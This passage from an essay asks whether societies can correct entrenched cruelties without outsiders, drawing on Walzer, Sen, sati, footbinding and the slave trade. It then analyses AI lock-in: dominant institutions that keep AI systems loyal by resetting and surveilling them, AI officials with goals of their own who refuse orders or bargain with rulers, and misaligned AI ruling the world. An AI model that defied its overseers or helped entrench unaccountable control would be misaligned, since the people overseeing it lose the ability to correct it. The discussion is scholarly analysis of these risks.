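Walzer contrasts this with the missionary, who brings his standard "in his luggage". People have to convert before they can follow the missionary's criticism, and local critics can use the new ideas only after fitting them into their existing culture. But nearly every society forbids murder and gross cruelty, so a foreigner who invokes those prohibitions does not have to convert anyone first. When Spanish missionaries in Central America condemned human sacrifice as against nature, the Aztecs probably did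 not understand them, but Walzer suspects that the argument agreed with the feelings of at least some of the victims. The Spaniards used the argument mainly to justify conquest.

This shows that local criticism is possible, but it does not show that such criticism succeeds. Walzer accepts that people may reject a critic's reinterpretation and continue to believe that they already have enough equality. Nor does being connected to a society make a critic right. Kasinath Tarkabagish, the pandit who defended tying widows to the pyre, was as much a member of Bengali society as Roy was, and he used the same books.

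### Sen and the distant spectator

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen worries about errors that everyone in a society shares, a problem he takes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith wrote that custom and fashion are the chief causes of the "irregular and discordant opinions" that different ages and nations hold about right and wrong. His most disturbing example was ancient Greece, where parents could leave unwanted newborns outdoors to die. This was legal even in Athens, and neither Plato nor Aristotle objected. Sagar (2025), in *Adam Smith, David Hume, and the Problem of Moral Relativism*, notes that scholars have paid little attention to this part of Smith's book.

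Smith's remedy was to look at our own conduct as an impartial spectator would, from some distance. Sen's *Adam Smith and the contemporary world* argues that this impartiality goes beyond the interests and concerns of "a local contracting group". He has in mind John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor. Sen calls this closed impartiality, because only members of the society take part. As openDemocracy's *amartya sen and idea of justice* explains, the veil removes the influence of private interests but does not open the members' values to scrutiny by outsiders, who might reveal hidden biases. An Athenian behind the veil would forget whether he owned land, but he might still believe, like everyone he knew, that newborns did not count. Sen's alternative,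 open impartiality, includes the views of people far away.

Outsiders' judgments are open to challenge. In *The idea of justice*, Sen treats a sense of injustice as a signal that needs critical examination, and the same presumably applies when the signal comes from abroad. Some philosophers also think Sen is unfair to Rawls. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) argues that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for open impartiality.

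For the historian of reform, it matters more whether the distant spectator has to be a real person. Smith distinguished the "man without", the real people who watch and judge us, from the "man within", our conscience. *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account* concedes that Sen's reading of Smith is somewhat unfaithful, and its title suggests that Sen has replaced the man within with the man without. If an imagined spectator is enough, a society's own members could imagine how it looks from a distance. Montesquieu criticised France in the voice of Usbek, an invented Persian traveller, and Walzer remarks that the real critic was a well-connected Frenchman. Li Ruzhen likewise invented a country ruled by women to attack footbinding.

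But authors can give an imagined stranger only the thoughts they can have themselves. Plato was exceptionally good at imagining other societies, and he still had no objection to leaving infants to die. In *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, Richardson (2021) offers a reason why real contact might do more. In Richardson's reading of Smith, other people form our consciences, and when those people include outsiders, we can revise judgements we would otherwise have taken for granted.

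Outsiders can help correct a society's error only if they do not share it. Many Europeans who saw a sati in the seventeenth century admired it. An Athenian who asked people in neighbouring Greek cities about exposing infants would mostly have heard that they did it too. On Sen's argument, then, the variety of foreign opinion matters more than the number of foreigners.

Sen asks how people notice a wrong, and Walzer asks how they persuade their neighbours to end it, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Kang Youwei needed both the comparison with other countries, which gave him a new reason to attack footbinding, and his standing as a Confucian scholar, which made people listen to him.

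### Causes that work only together

In a 1965 article, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (not Gerry Mackie, who wrote on footbinding) explained how something can be a cause without being sufficient or necessary. Suppose a short circuit starts a fire that burns down a house. The short circuit was not sufficient, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not necessary either, because houses also burn down for other reasons. But given everything else that was present, there would have been no fire without the short circuit.

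He called such a cause an INUS condition, which stands for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, suppose a result R happens whenever A and B occur together, or whenever C and D do:

(A and B) or (C and D) → R

Suppose A and B together are enough to bring about R, but neither is enough alone, and R could also have come about through C and D. A is then an INUS condition of R, meaning that it is a necessary part of a combination that is sufficient for R but not the only way to produce it.

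The evidence from Brazil suggests that its slave trade ended through a combination of naval raids on the ports and a Brazilian government able to enforce its own law, neither of which would have been enough alone. Fear of the next slave revolt might have been part of a different combination of causes that would have ended the trade some years later. If so, the external and internal accounts of 1850 can both be right about the cause they emphasise, and are wrong only if they rule out the need for the other.

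The test is whether the other inputs would have been enough without the one in question. Roy's scriptural argument may not have been needed, because Bentinck might have relied on his own appeal to justice and humanity alone. The argument's general resemblance to the law does not make it an INUS condition, which is a necessary part of a set of causes that were together sufficient for the law.

J. L. Mackie also pointed out that we look for causes against a background we take for granted, which he called the causal field. A fire investigator, for example, doesn't list oxygen as the cause of a house fire. Much of the disagreement about sati comes from people choosing different backgrounds. Edward Thompson could credit Bentinck personally because the new element in 1829, compared with Bengal under Lord Amherst, was a governor-general willing to act. If the comparison is instead with a Bengal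 that the Company had never conquered, the new element was the Company. Both comparisons are valid, but only the second helps us guess what would happen in a society that no outsider rules.

### Why percentages of credit fail

People often try to settle such quarrels by dividing the credit, perhaps 70 percent for the British and 30 percent for Indian reformers. This makes sense when each group's efforts work independently. If one society persuades 30 families to stop binding feet and another persuades 10 families elsewhere, the first deserves three quarters of the credit for the 40.

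The calculation fails when a reform needs both foreign pressure and local enforcement. If either were missing, the whole reform would be lost, so foreigners and local officials each seem to deserve 100 percent of the credit, which adds up to 200 percent.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the same point about genes and environment. If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't sensibly say how much of the wall each man built.

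Mathematicians can still make the shares add up to 100 percent. One method is to imagine the inputs arriving in every possible order, credit whichever one completes the reform each time, and take the average. If there are two inputs and both are needed, each comes last half the time and gets 50 percent. But the shares depend on how finely we divide the inputs. Suppose we count Palmerston's orders and the navy's ships separately, since the raids on Brazil needed both. Each of the three necessary inputs now gets a third, so Britain's share rises from a half to two thirds, although nothing in the history has changed.

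It is more useful to estimate how much difference each input made. If emancipation in Jamaica would have come five years later without the rising of 1831, then the rising brought it forward by five years, which is a real quantity even if nobody can measure it well. We can estimate the effect of the petitions in Britain separately, and the two estimates don't have to add up to a fixed total.

### A count of ten invented reforms

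In an invented example, a historian collects ten cases in which a society gave up an entrenched cruelty. She codes six as external and four as internal. She answers "four" when asked how many would have happened without outsiders.

A colleague then records which inputs each of the same ten cases needed. Of the six external reforms, four needed foreign law or force, and two needed only foreign ideas. Of the four internal ones, one needed nothing foreign, two needed foreign ideas, and one needed a foreign audience.

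| First coding | What it needed from outside | Cases | Survive without outsiders if the ideas remain available | Survive if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | Law or force | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| External | Ideas only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Internal | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal | Ideas only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Internal | An audience | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **5** | **1** |

Five reforms survive if people can still get the foreign ideas, for instance from old books, and one survives if they cannot. The first historian's count of four is close to five partly by luck. Only three of her four internal cases are among the five, since the fourth needed an audience. The other two are external cases.

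The answer now depends mostly on whether the ideas are available, which the original coding did not record. Ideas may be unavailable because a government burned the books, or because the foreign society that would have thought of them never existed.

The colleague's coding depends on many uncertain judgements. "Needed" means that the reform would have failed without the input, and the evidence from real cases is seldom good enough to show this. People might also have found a substitute for the input. A reformer without Benezet's book could have read the travellers' accounts that Benezet used and reached the same conclusion a few years later. Allowing for substitutes would raise both totals, but no historian could calculate by how much.

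### The practices that never ended

All ten cases are in the table because the practice ended, so the table can at best show how many of these successes would have happened without outsiders. The five out of ten therefore doesn't mean that a society without outsiders has a 50 percent chance of correcting a given mistake. The same limit applies to the first historian's four out of ten and the pessimistic one out of ten.

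To calculate a rate of reform, we would also need to count the practices that did not end. Suppose the societies in the invented example had 20 entrenched cruelties and ended ten, five of them without outsiders. Then 25 percent of the cruelties ended without outsiders. If there had been 200 cruelties, the rate would be 2.5 percent, but the table would look the same. The rate would also need to cover a stated period, because otherwise a custom that ends after a thousand years counts the same as one that ends after fifty.

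We cannot tell whether outside pressure works without counting the cases where it failed. Suppose outside powers pressed for change in 60 cases and got it only in the six external ones, while four of the 20 practices they left alone ended anyway. Counting only the successes, pressure looks effective, with six reforms against four. But practices under pressure ended 10 percent of the time, and those left alone ended 20 percent of the time. Pressure could have been useless, or outsiders could have targeted the customs that were hardest to end.

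Scholars have known about this gap for some time. Acharya complains that research on norms tends to seek out cases of fundamental moral change and so avoids "the dog who didn't bark". He takes the phrase, an allusion to a Sherlock Holmes story in which a watchdog's silence is the vital clue, from fellow political scientist Jeffrey Checkel. Histories of reform do include some cases without such change, among them Kenya, the Manchu bans on footbinding, the Japanese decree of 646 against *junshi*, and Vidyasagar's campaign for a law against polygamy. But these are on record because somebody campaigned or legislated, and a cruelty that nobody challenged leaves no such evidence.

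Archival research cannot find cruelties that we have not yet recognised. A list of entrenched moral mistakes drawn up in ancient Athens would not have included exposing infants, and a list drawn up today presumably has omissions too. These missing cases are the failures that matter most for a rate of self-correction.

### When the enforcer leaves

The distinction between external and internal is still useful in one case, when a ban depends on someone punishing offenders. We should then ask who that is, whether they belong to the society, and what happens if they leave, because foreign police stop enforcing a ban once they go home, while people keep an idea after the foreigner who brought it has left.

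Acharya expects localised norms to last longer because people adopted them voluntarily, whereas they may accept an imposed rule only as a tactic. He asserts this more than he tests it, but the American South after the Civil War fits. White Southerners regarded the federal troops there as an outside power, though Black voters did not. The troops stopped protecting Black voters in 1877, and within about three decades the Southern states had taken the vote from most of them, although slavery did not come back.

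A reform can also begin as external and later become domestic. After the British left India in 1947, Indian governments were free to legalise sati but did not, and in 1987 Parliament strengthened the ban of its own accord. The label "external" therefore fits Bentinck's 1829 ban but not the 1987 law, though the later law's preamble echoes the earlier one.

We can tell when a ban stopped depending on its foreign enforcer by finding the first date on which the local government could safely have repealed it. For sati in the former British provinces, this was 1947. For the Brazilian slave trade, it was probably 1869, when Britain repealed the Aberdeen Act and so gave up the threat that Palmerston had wanted to keep in reserve. The last known attempt to land slaves had been more than a decade earlier, and Brazil did not reopen the trade.

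## Could a world without outsiders correct itself?

After Britain repealed the Aberdeen Act in 1869, Brazil was free to reopen the slave trade, but other countries could still have objected. A world order with no outsiders would face no such objections if it brought the trade back. Such an order could be a democracy, a loose federation or a dictatorship. Writers who doubt that it could correct its mistakes usually imagine a dictatorship, while those who think it could usually imagine a democracy, so they disagree partly about which kind people are likely to build.

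### Caplan's problem of succession

In a post on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian states, which try to control every part of life, were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell in a world war after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao died.

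Caplan concluded that a totalitarian state lasts only if its rulers can find successors who still believe in it. Rival free states make this hard. A regime that wants to keep up with them has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn may demoralise them. Under a world government, rulers could cut their heirs off from other ways of life without falling behind anyone. Caplan therefore thought the main political danger was movement towards world government, and the main technological danger was anything that solved the succession problem. In the finished chapter, which he quoted on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, though he admitted this was guesswork.

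The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, adds that a global regime would also have no rival able to overthrow it.

Kang Youwei's campaign against footbinding, which drew on comparisons with stronger countries, fits Caplan's argument well. An emperor who wanted to protect footbinding could have kept scholars from reading foreign books, but this would have made his country even weaker against Japan. In a world without outsiders, he could have banned the books without that risk.

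Caplan had only a few totalitarian states to study, and all of them had rivals, so nobody has seen how such a state would fare without them. One of his readers, Tim Worstall, suggested ancient Egypt as a possible example, since it lasted for thousands of years with little outside pressure to change. He asked where people under a world government would find an example of something better.

### AI institutions with fixed values

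Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, extend the worry to any set of values, good or bad. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They also assume a "dominant institution" with unchallenged military and economic power, which most of the world's major powers might agree to set up. They argue that such an institution could pursue fixed values for at least millions of years, unless something external stopped it or its values required it to stop. They argue only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

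They list four things that have destabilised past governments and argue that each might stop mattering. If the world had a single government, no other state could invade it or set an example that undermined it. AI systems, unlike human rulers, would not age or die. New technologies have often changed people's values, as farming did when it favoured hierarchy, but an institution that was already dominant could control their effects. Rebels have often won because soldiers or officials joined them or stood aside, which loyal AI systems would not do.

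The evidence on ageing is mixed. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first. A ruler who had already made coups and invasions impossible would gain much more from living for ever.

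The dominant institution would first have to remember its values. Written laws leave gaps, as the Company's judges found when they had to ask their pandits at what age infancy ended. The institution could instead store whole artificial minds that understood its values and could answer questions about new cases. It could keep many copies in different places and go by the majority. If each copy of a yes-or-no record has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent.

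Copying guards against accidents but preserves any mistake in the original. An institution that had stored the Company's rules on sati would keep applying them exactly, including the rule that allowed a mother to be burned once her youngest child had turned three.

The institution would also need AI systems that pursued its values and continued to do so. Getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and his co-authors think a dominant institution would face an easier version, because it would need only human-level AI and could take its time without fear of competitors. They worry more about drift, because an AI system has to keep learning to do its job, and what it learns might change its values.

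Their main remedy is to start an unaltered copy of the original system and ask it to judge the experienced one's new beliefs. The institution could also give several copies the same arguments in different orders, and regularly reset its working systems to an earlier state. If an argument kept unsettling the systems, the institution could stop them from encountering it. It could even halt all progress in philosophy.

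These precautions would hinder moral learning as well as corruption, as the three authors acknowledge. If the courts in Bengal had kept copies of the pandits who ruled on sati in 1805, and had asked those copies to approve every later change of mind, the copies might have objected in 1817, when Mrityunjay ruled that a widow could withdraw her pledge to burn. They might have reported that his views had drifted. In fact, the courts employed living pandits, who changed their rulings over the years.

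Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If AI systems did every essential job, people could not weaken it by refusing to work. It could even assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight computer chips that together probably matched or exceeded the processing speed of a human brain, and the price of computing has been falling for decades. But the authors think the institution could manage with much less surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from building rival armies or weapons of mass destruction, and from leaving for space to found an independent society.

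They consider their arguments about storing values and defending the institution solid, but are less certain that it could prevent drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and stops developing. They also allow that if careful moral reasoning leads everyone to similar conclusions wherever they start, only institutions that refused such reasoning could keep whatever values they liked. Founders might also build the institution to resist every kind of change except a few they endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection, in which case the same technology could protect a society's means of correcting itself.

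### The futures least willing to change

Critics of the option value argument think survivors in the worst futures are the least likely to choose better. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* asks why a world would be so terrible if its people were able and willing to reflect together and change course. It quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who expect indifferent or malicious agents to cause most future harm and to make worse decisions than people could today. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who worries about accidents that pass a point of no return before anyone compassionate can intervene.

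As an invented example, suppose there are 100 possible futures, each with one grave mistake. In 60 decent futures, the mistake does 1 unit of harm and people have an 80 percent chance of correcting it. In 40 bad futures, it does 10 units and they have a 5 percent chance. On average, 50 of the 100 mistakes get corrected, 48 in the decent futures and 2 in the bad ones. But those corrections prevent only 68 of the 460 units of harm, or about 15 percent. Someone who knew only that societies correct half their mistakes would be far too hopeful about how much harm they prevent.

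Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. A commenter on the post argues that even people who reflected carefully might choose terrible futures, because many humans value things like harsh retribution.

The debate mostly contrasts thoughtful altruists with indifferent or cruel rulers. Ancient Athens and eighteenth-century Britain fit neither description, since their people argued seriously about justice while most of them accepted the exposure of infants or the slave trade. A similar society with no outsiders might well correct itself on many subjects and still overlook one terrible wrong for centuries, and the critics' argument gives little basis for estimating how often that would happen.

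### The liberal reply

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib reply directly to *AGI and Lock-in*. They think markets and democracy have steered societies through upheavals such as the Industrial Revolution and remain the best way to govern the far future. Democracy lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies. Election losers accept the result because they expect another chance to win. Voters don't need to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more in future, because people will be less certain which policies work and bad ones will be easier to entrench.

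They also address the fear that people will avoid moral arguments that might change their minds. They reply that a visionary can protect his beliefs by retreating to the desert, but they may die with him. An evangelist who wants to spread his beliefs has to talk to people who may persuade him instead. If open discussion tends towards the truth, groups that are open to argument should win in the long run.

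Goldstein and Salib rely on much the same mechanism as Caplan, in which people who shut themselves off lose out to competitors. In a closed order, this could work only between groups inside the order. Goldstein and Salib imagine plenty of such groups in a vast federation of planets, some of them fairly isolated and self-governing, with fewer shared rules at each higher level. Planets that independent could act as outsiders to one another, so the federation is hardly a closed order.

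As for lock-in, they point out that no institution in history has been dominant in the sense that *AGI and Lock-in* requires. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent such dominance, and they doubt that people in liberal democracies would agree to create it. This is a good objection to the idea that the major powers might agree to give up their independence, but it works less well against a gradual process, which *AGI and Lock-in* also describes. AGI might bring change so fast that people wanted more stability to keep themselves safe during their own lifetimes. They could secure a few decades of stability, then a few centuries, without ever choosing a permanent set of values.

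The liberal case has some historical support. The British Parliament abolished colonial slavery a year after it gave more people the vote, and an elected Indian Parliament passed the 1987 law against sati. But voters notice best what happens to themselves. An elected council in Bengal would probably have rejected the law on widow remarriage. Counting widows' votes might have changed that result, but some victims of moral mistakes, such as infants in democratic Athens, cannot vote under any system.

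Goldstein and Salib do not claim that liberalism will always produce moral progress, and they doubt their case depends on it. They judge institutions mainly by how well people get what they prefer, so they think a future with fixed values could still be very good if markets and democracy worked well. But a cruel custom that most people prefer is the kind of mistake that self-correction is supposed to end.

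Their proposals for AI voters raise a similar problem. Because whoever could afford the most computers might create enough AI voters to win every election, they suggest several safeguards, including a cap on the AI share of the vote and rules that new AI systems vary randomly in ideology and that all of them hold basic liberal values. The last rule would be a mild form of lock-in, especially if the constitution protected it, as they suggest for many of these rules. Random variation would keep producing dissenters, some of whom might object to things that no human voter had noticed.

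Even an undemocratic closed order could change course if its rulers were mortal and its libraries stayed open. China and Japan did so when they restricted the custom of dying with one's master. Each succession would give critics a new ruler to persuade, a chance they would not get if rulers never died.

### Ideas and comparison after closure

Whether a closed order could correct itself also depends on which of the outsiders' contributions it would lose and whether AI could replace them. The table also includes local officials, who are not outsiders, because past rulers could not enforce anything without them.

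| Input | What a closed order loses by definition | What AI could suppress or replace | What AI could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | New ideas from independent societies | Access to old books and arguments | Translations, forgotten arguments, new ones |
| Comparison and shame | Living foreign examples | Regional differences, if everyone uses the same AI | An opposing view in a like-minded group |
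| An audience | Foreign listeners with power of their own | Private contact between critics | A patient listener without power |
| Refuge | Any place outside the order's reach | Hiding places within it | Little, unless the order allows safe regions |
| Money | Foreign funds | Secret donations | Cheap help with campaigning |
| Law | Laws that an outside power imposes | Human judges and lawmakers | Consistent application of a reform |
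| Force | Foreign armies and navies | Human soldiers and police | Enforcement of a reform |
| Local officials | Nothing | Their labour, and so their power to refuse | Officials that refuse cruel orders, if someone builds them |

Old ideas are the most likely to survive closure. In the invented count of ten reforms, five succeeded if old ideas survived and only one if they didn't. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution would have little reason to censor, because people who could not threaten it could safely read whatever they liked. A future Roy might publish freely and win over most of his readers, yet change nothing. The institution would have a reason to suppress an argument only if the argument might make its AI systems disloyal.

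People could still read that past societies had lived without a custom, though its defenders could answer that times had changed. An AI system trained on the writings of many societies might argue the case against the custom better than a book, by answering objections as a Quaker abolitionist would have. But if it had learned mainly from its own society, it would probably share that society's errors.

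A world without outsiders might also help some reformers. Another of Caplan's readers, Herb Kahler, observed that a world government would deprive would-be despots of a foreign enemy to justify their power. Defenders of a custom would likewise be unable to call its critics foreign agents. Kenyan nationalists, for example, could not have defended female circumcision as resistance to foreigners.

### Does using AI narrow opinion?

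Even without censorship, people might stop disagreeing if they all took advice from the same few AI systems. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. These models learn from what people write, and people then learn from the models. People may treat a model's answer as independent support for an opinion it partly got from them, counting their own evidence twice. Developers then train the next model on what those people write.

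Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop. Users each try to estimate an unknown number by taking repeated, imperfect measurements, and an AI adviser combines their beliefs and reports the result back to them. N is the number of users plus the adviser. The adviser gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the adviser's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own. The group becomes confident in a false answer whenever

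(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. New measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth below this threshold, but above it, confidence in the repeated opinions grows faster than new measurements can correct them.

The users in this model never talk to each other or realise that the adviser learns from them. Qiu and colleagues concede that fact-checking would work against the effect they model, and that people probably trust an adviser's summary less as the group behind it grows. It is also unclear what would count as measuring whether a custom is wrong.

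They next used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people and the adviser they consulted. The simulated people discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum, and on each topic they converged near one extreme. But because the same model simulated everyone, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the adviser, the agreement may reflect GPT-4.1-Nano's behavior more than how people would behave.

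Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and looked mainly at the 2.5 percent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They scored the diversity of these concepts from 0, if all were identical, to 1, if all were unrelated. Over the year, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, and both changes were statistically significant.

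They also tested whether diversity began to fall faster when a new model version replaced an old one. On their main measure, it did at all three updates they could study. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six estimates suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies could run most easily. The drops are also hard to interpret because messages to a chatbot show what people use it for, which may not be what they believe. A student who starts using it for one kind of ethics essay will send less varied messages without having changed his mind.

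Two papers from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether writing is becoming more alike. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which ChatGPT improved individual writers' stories but made the stories as a group more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction and found that their vocabulary had widened, by 18.9 percent on one measure. But papers from 2021 to 2025 shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than those of the previous decade.

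Adding AI to a discussion may even make people's posts more varied. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), the average similarity between human posts was 0.40 without AI and about 0.30 with it. Discussions between AI systems alone, however, were much less varied than human ones. In a simulation in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral AI had more influence on like-minded groups than on mixed ones, perhaps because it introduced a view the group lacked. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found in an experiment with 83 people that participants changed their opinions more after talking to a chatbot that consistently opposed them.

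AI might therefore do part of a foreign critic's work, but someone has to decide whether it challenges its users or agrees with them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a personal assistant that closely matches its user's past preferences. The user comes to trust and rely on the assistant, which then holds him to those preferences even as norms change around him. Persuasion can also work for either side of a moral question. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations with a persuasive chatbot changed people's moral judgements, and the change was still measurable after 14 days.

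The supply of new ideas could shrink too. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) assesses a model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who get private answers from AI stop contributing to public knowledge. Kallel cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, but thinks the collapse the model allows is avoidable.

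These studies measure the variety of words, topics or opinions in a group, which is only loosely related to whether a society can notice a moral mistake. Roy would hardly have changed an average of this kind in Bengal in 1818. A more useful study would test whether people who rely on AI still make unpopular moral objections, and whether those objections reach anyone who can act on them.

### Critics with nowhere to go

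Reformers can find an audience under their own government. When William Knibb told the British public about slavery in Jamaica, his listeners lived under the same crown as the slaves and planters, and they could put pressure on Parliament. A world without outsiders could work in the same way if voters in one region had power over what happened in another. But a campaign like the one against Argentina's junta would fail if the world government was committing the abuse, because the victims would have no other government to appeal to.

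Refuge abroad would be harder to replace. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. Kang Youwei survived the end of his reforms in 1898 because he could flee to Japan, beyond the Empress Dowager's reach. A federation might let critics move to a more tolerant region, but only while the central government permitted it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a dominant institution that would prevent unauthorised departures into space because the people who left could build a rival.

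Nobody outside could impose a law or send a navy, so reformers would have to persuade the order's rulers or voters. If they succeeded, AI enforcement might make their reform far more effective than most past ones. AI officials with no interest in coffee or bribes could have enforced Brazil's neglected law of 1831 by freeing the Africans as they landed. But the same officials would have enforced slave owners' property rights just as reliably before Brazil changed its law.

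### Officials who could refuse

Past rulers needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refused or went further than the law allowed. Officials at Gaya and Jessore, for example, stopped burnings that no law forbade. AI officials who followed the Company's rules exactly would have let many of those widows burn. Human discretion also did great harm, as when Brazilian officials took bribes from slave traders.

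Goldstein and Salib doubt that AI officials would be so obedient. They argue that AI systems may have goals of their own, and that rulers might have to bargain with them as they have with people. If so, the power to refuse would pass from human officials to AI ones, who might use it to protect victims or to serve themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that the institution has solved this problem, and predicts that if nobody does, misaligned AI systems will probably rule the world.

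The historical comparison is weakest here because no past society was both global and able to enforce its rules without human cooperation. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that no totalitarian state has come close to the dominance it wanted, but that there is some chance AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons could change this. The Company relied on village headmen to report burnings, and the Manchus could not enforce their bans on footbinding. Tokugawa Japan was unusually isolated, but its shoguns depended on lords and samurai, and it had neighbours. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, the shogunate began to rearm with the guns it had almost given up.

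We therefore cannot infer from these cases how often a closed order run by AI would correct itself. They are most useful for understanding customs that families maintain among themselves, since families can sometimes abandon those without a government's help. The pledge at Xiamen required only other willing families, so families could still use that method in a closed order that did not regulate marriage.

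A practice on which the order depended would be much harder to end. *AGI and Lock-in* raises one possible example when it notes that AI systems might matter morally, in which case repeatedly testing and resetting them could do enormous harm. An institution that reset its AI officials to keep them loyal would depend on the practice even more than Brazil's governments depended on slave-grown coffee, and it would reset any official that came to think the practice was wrong.
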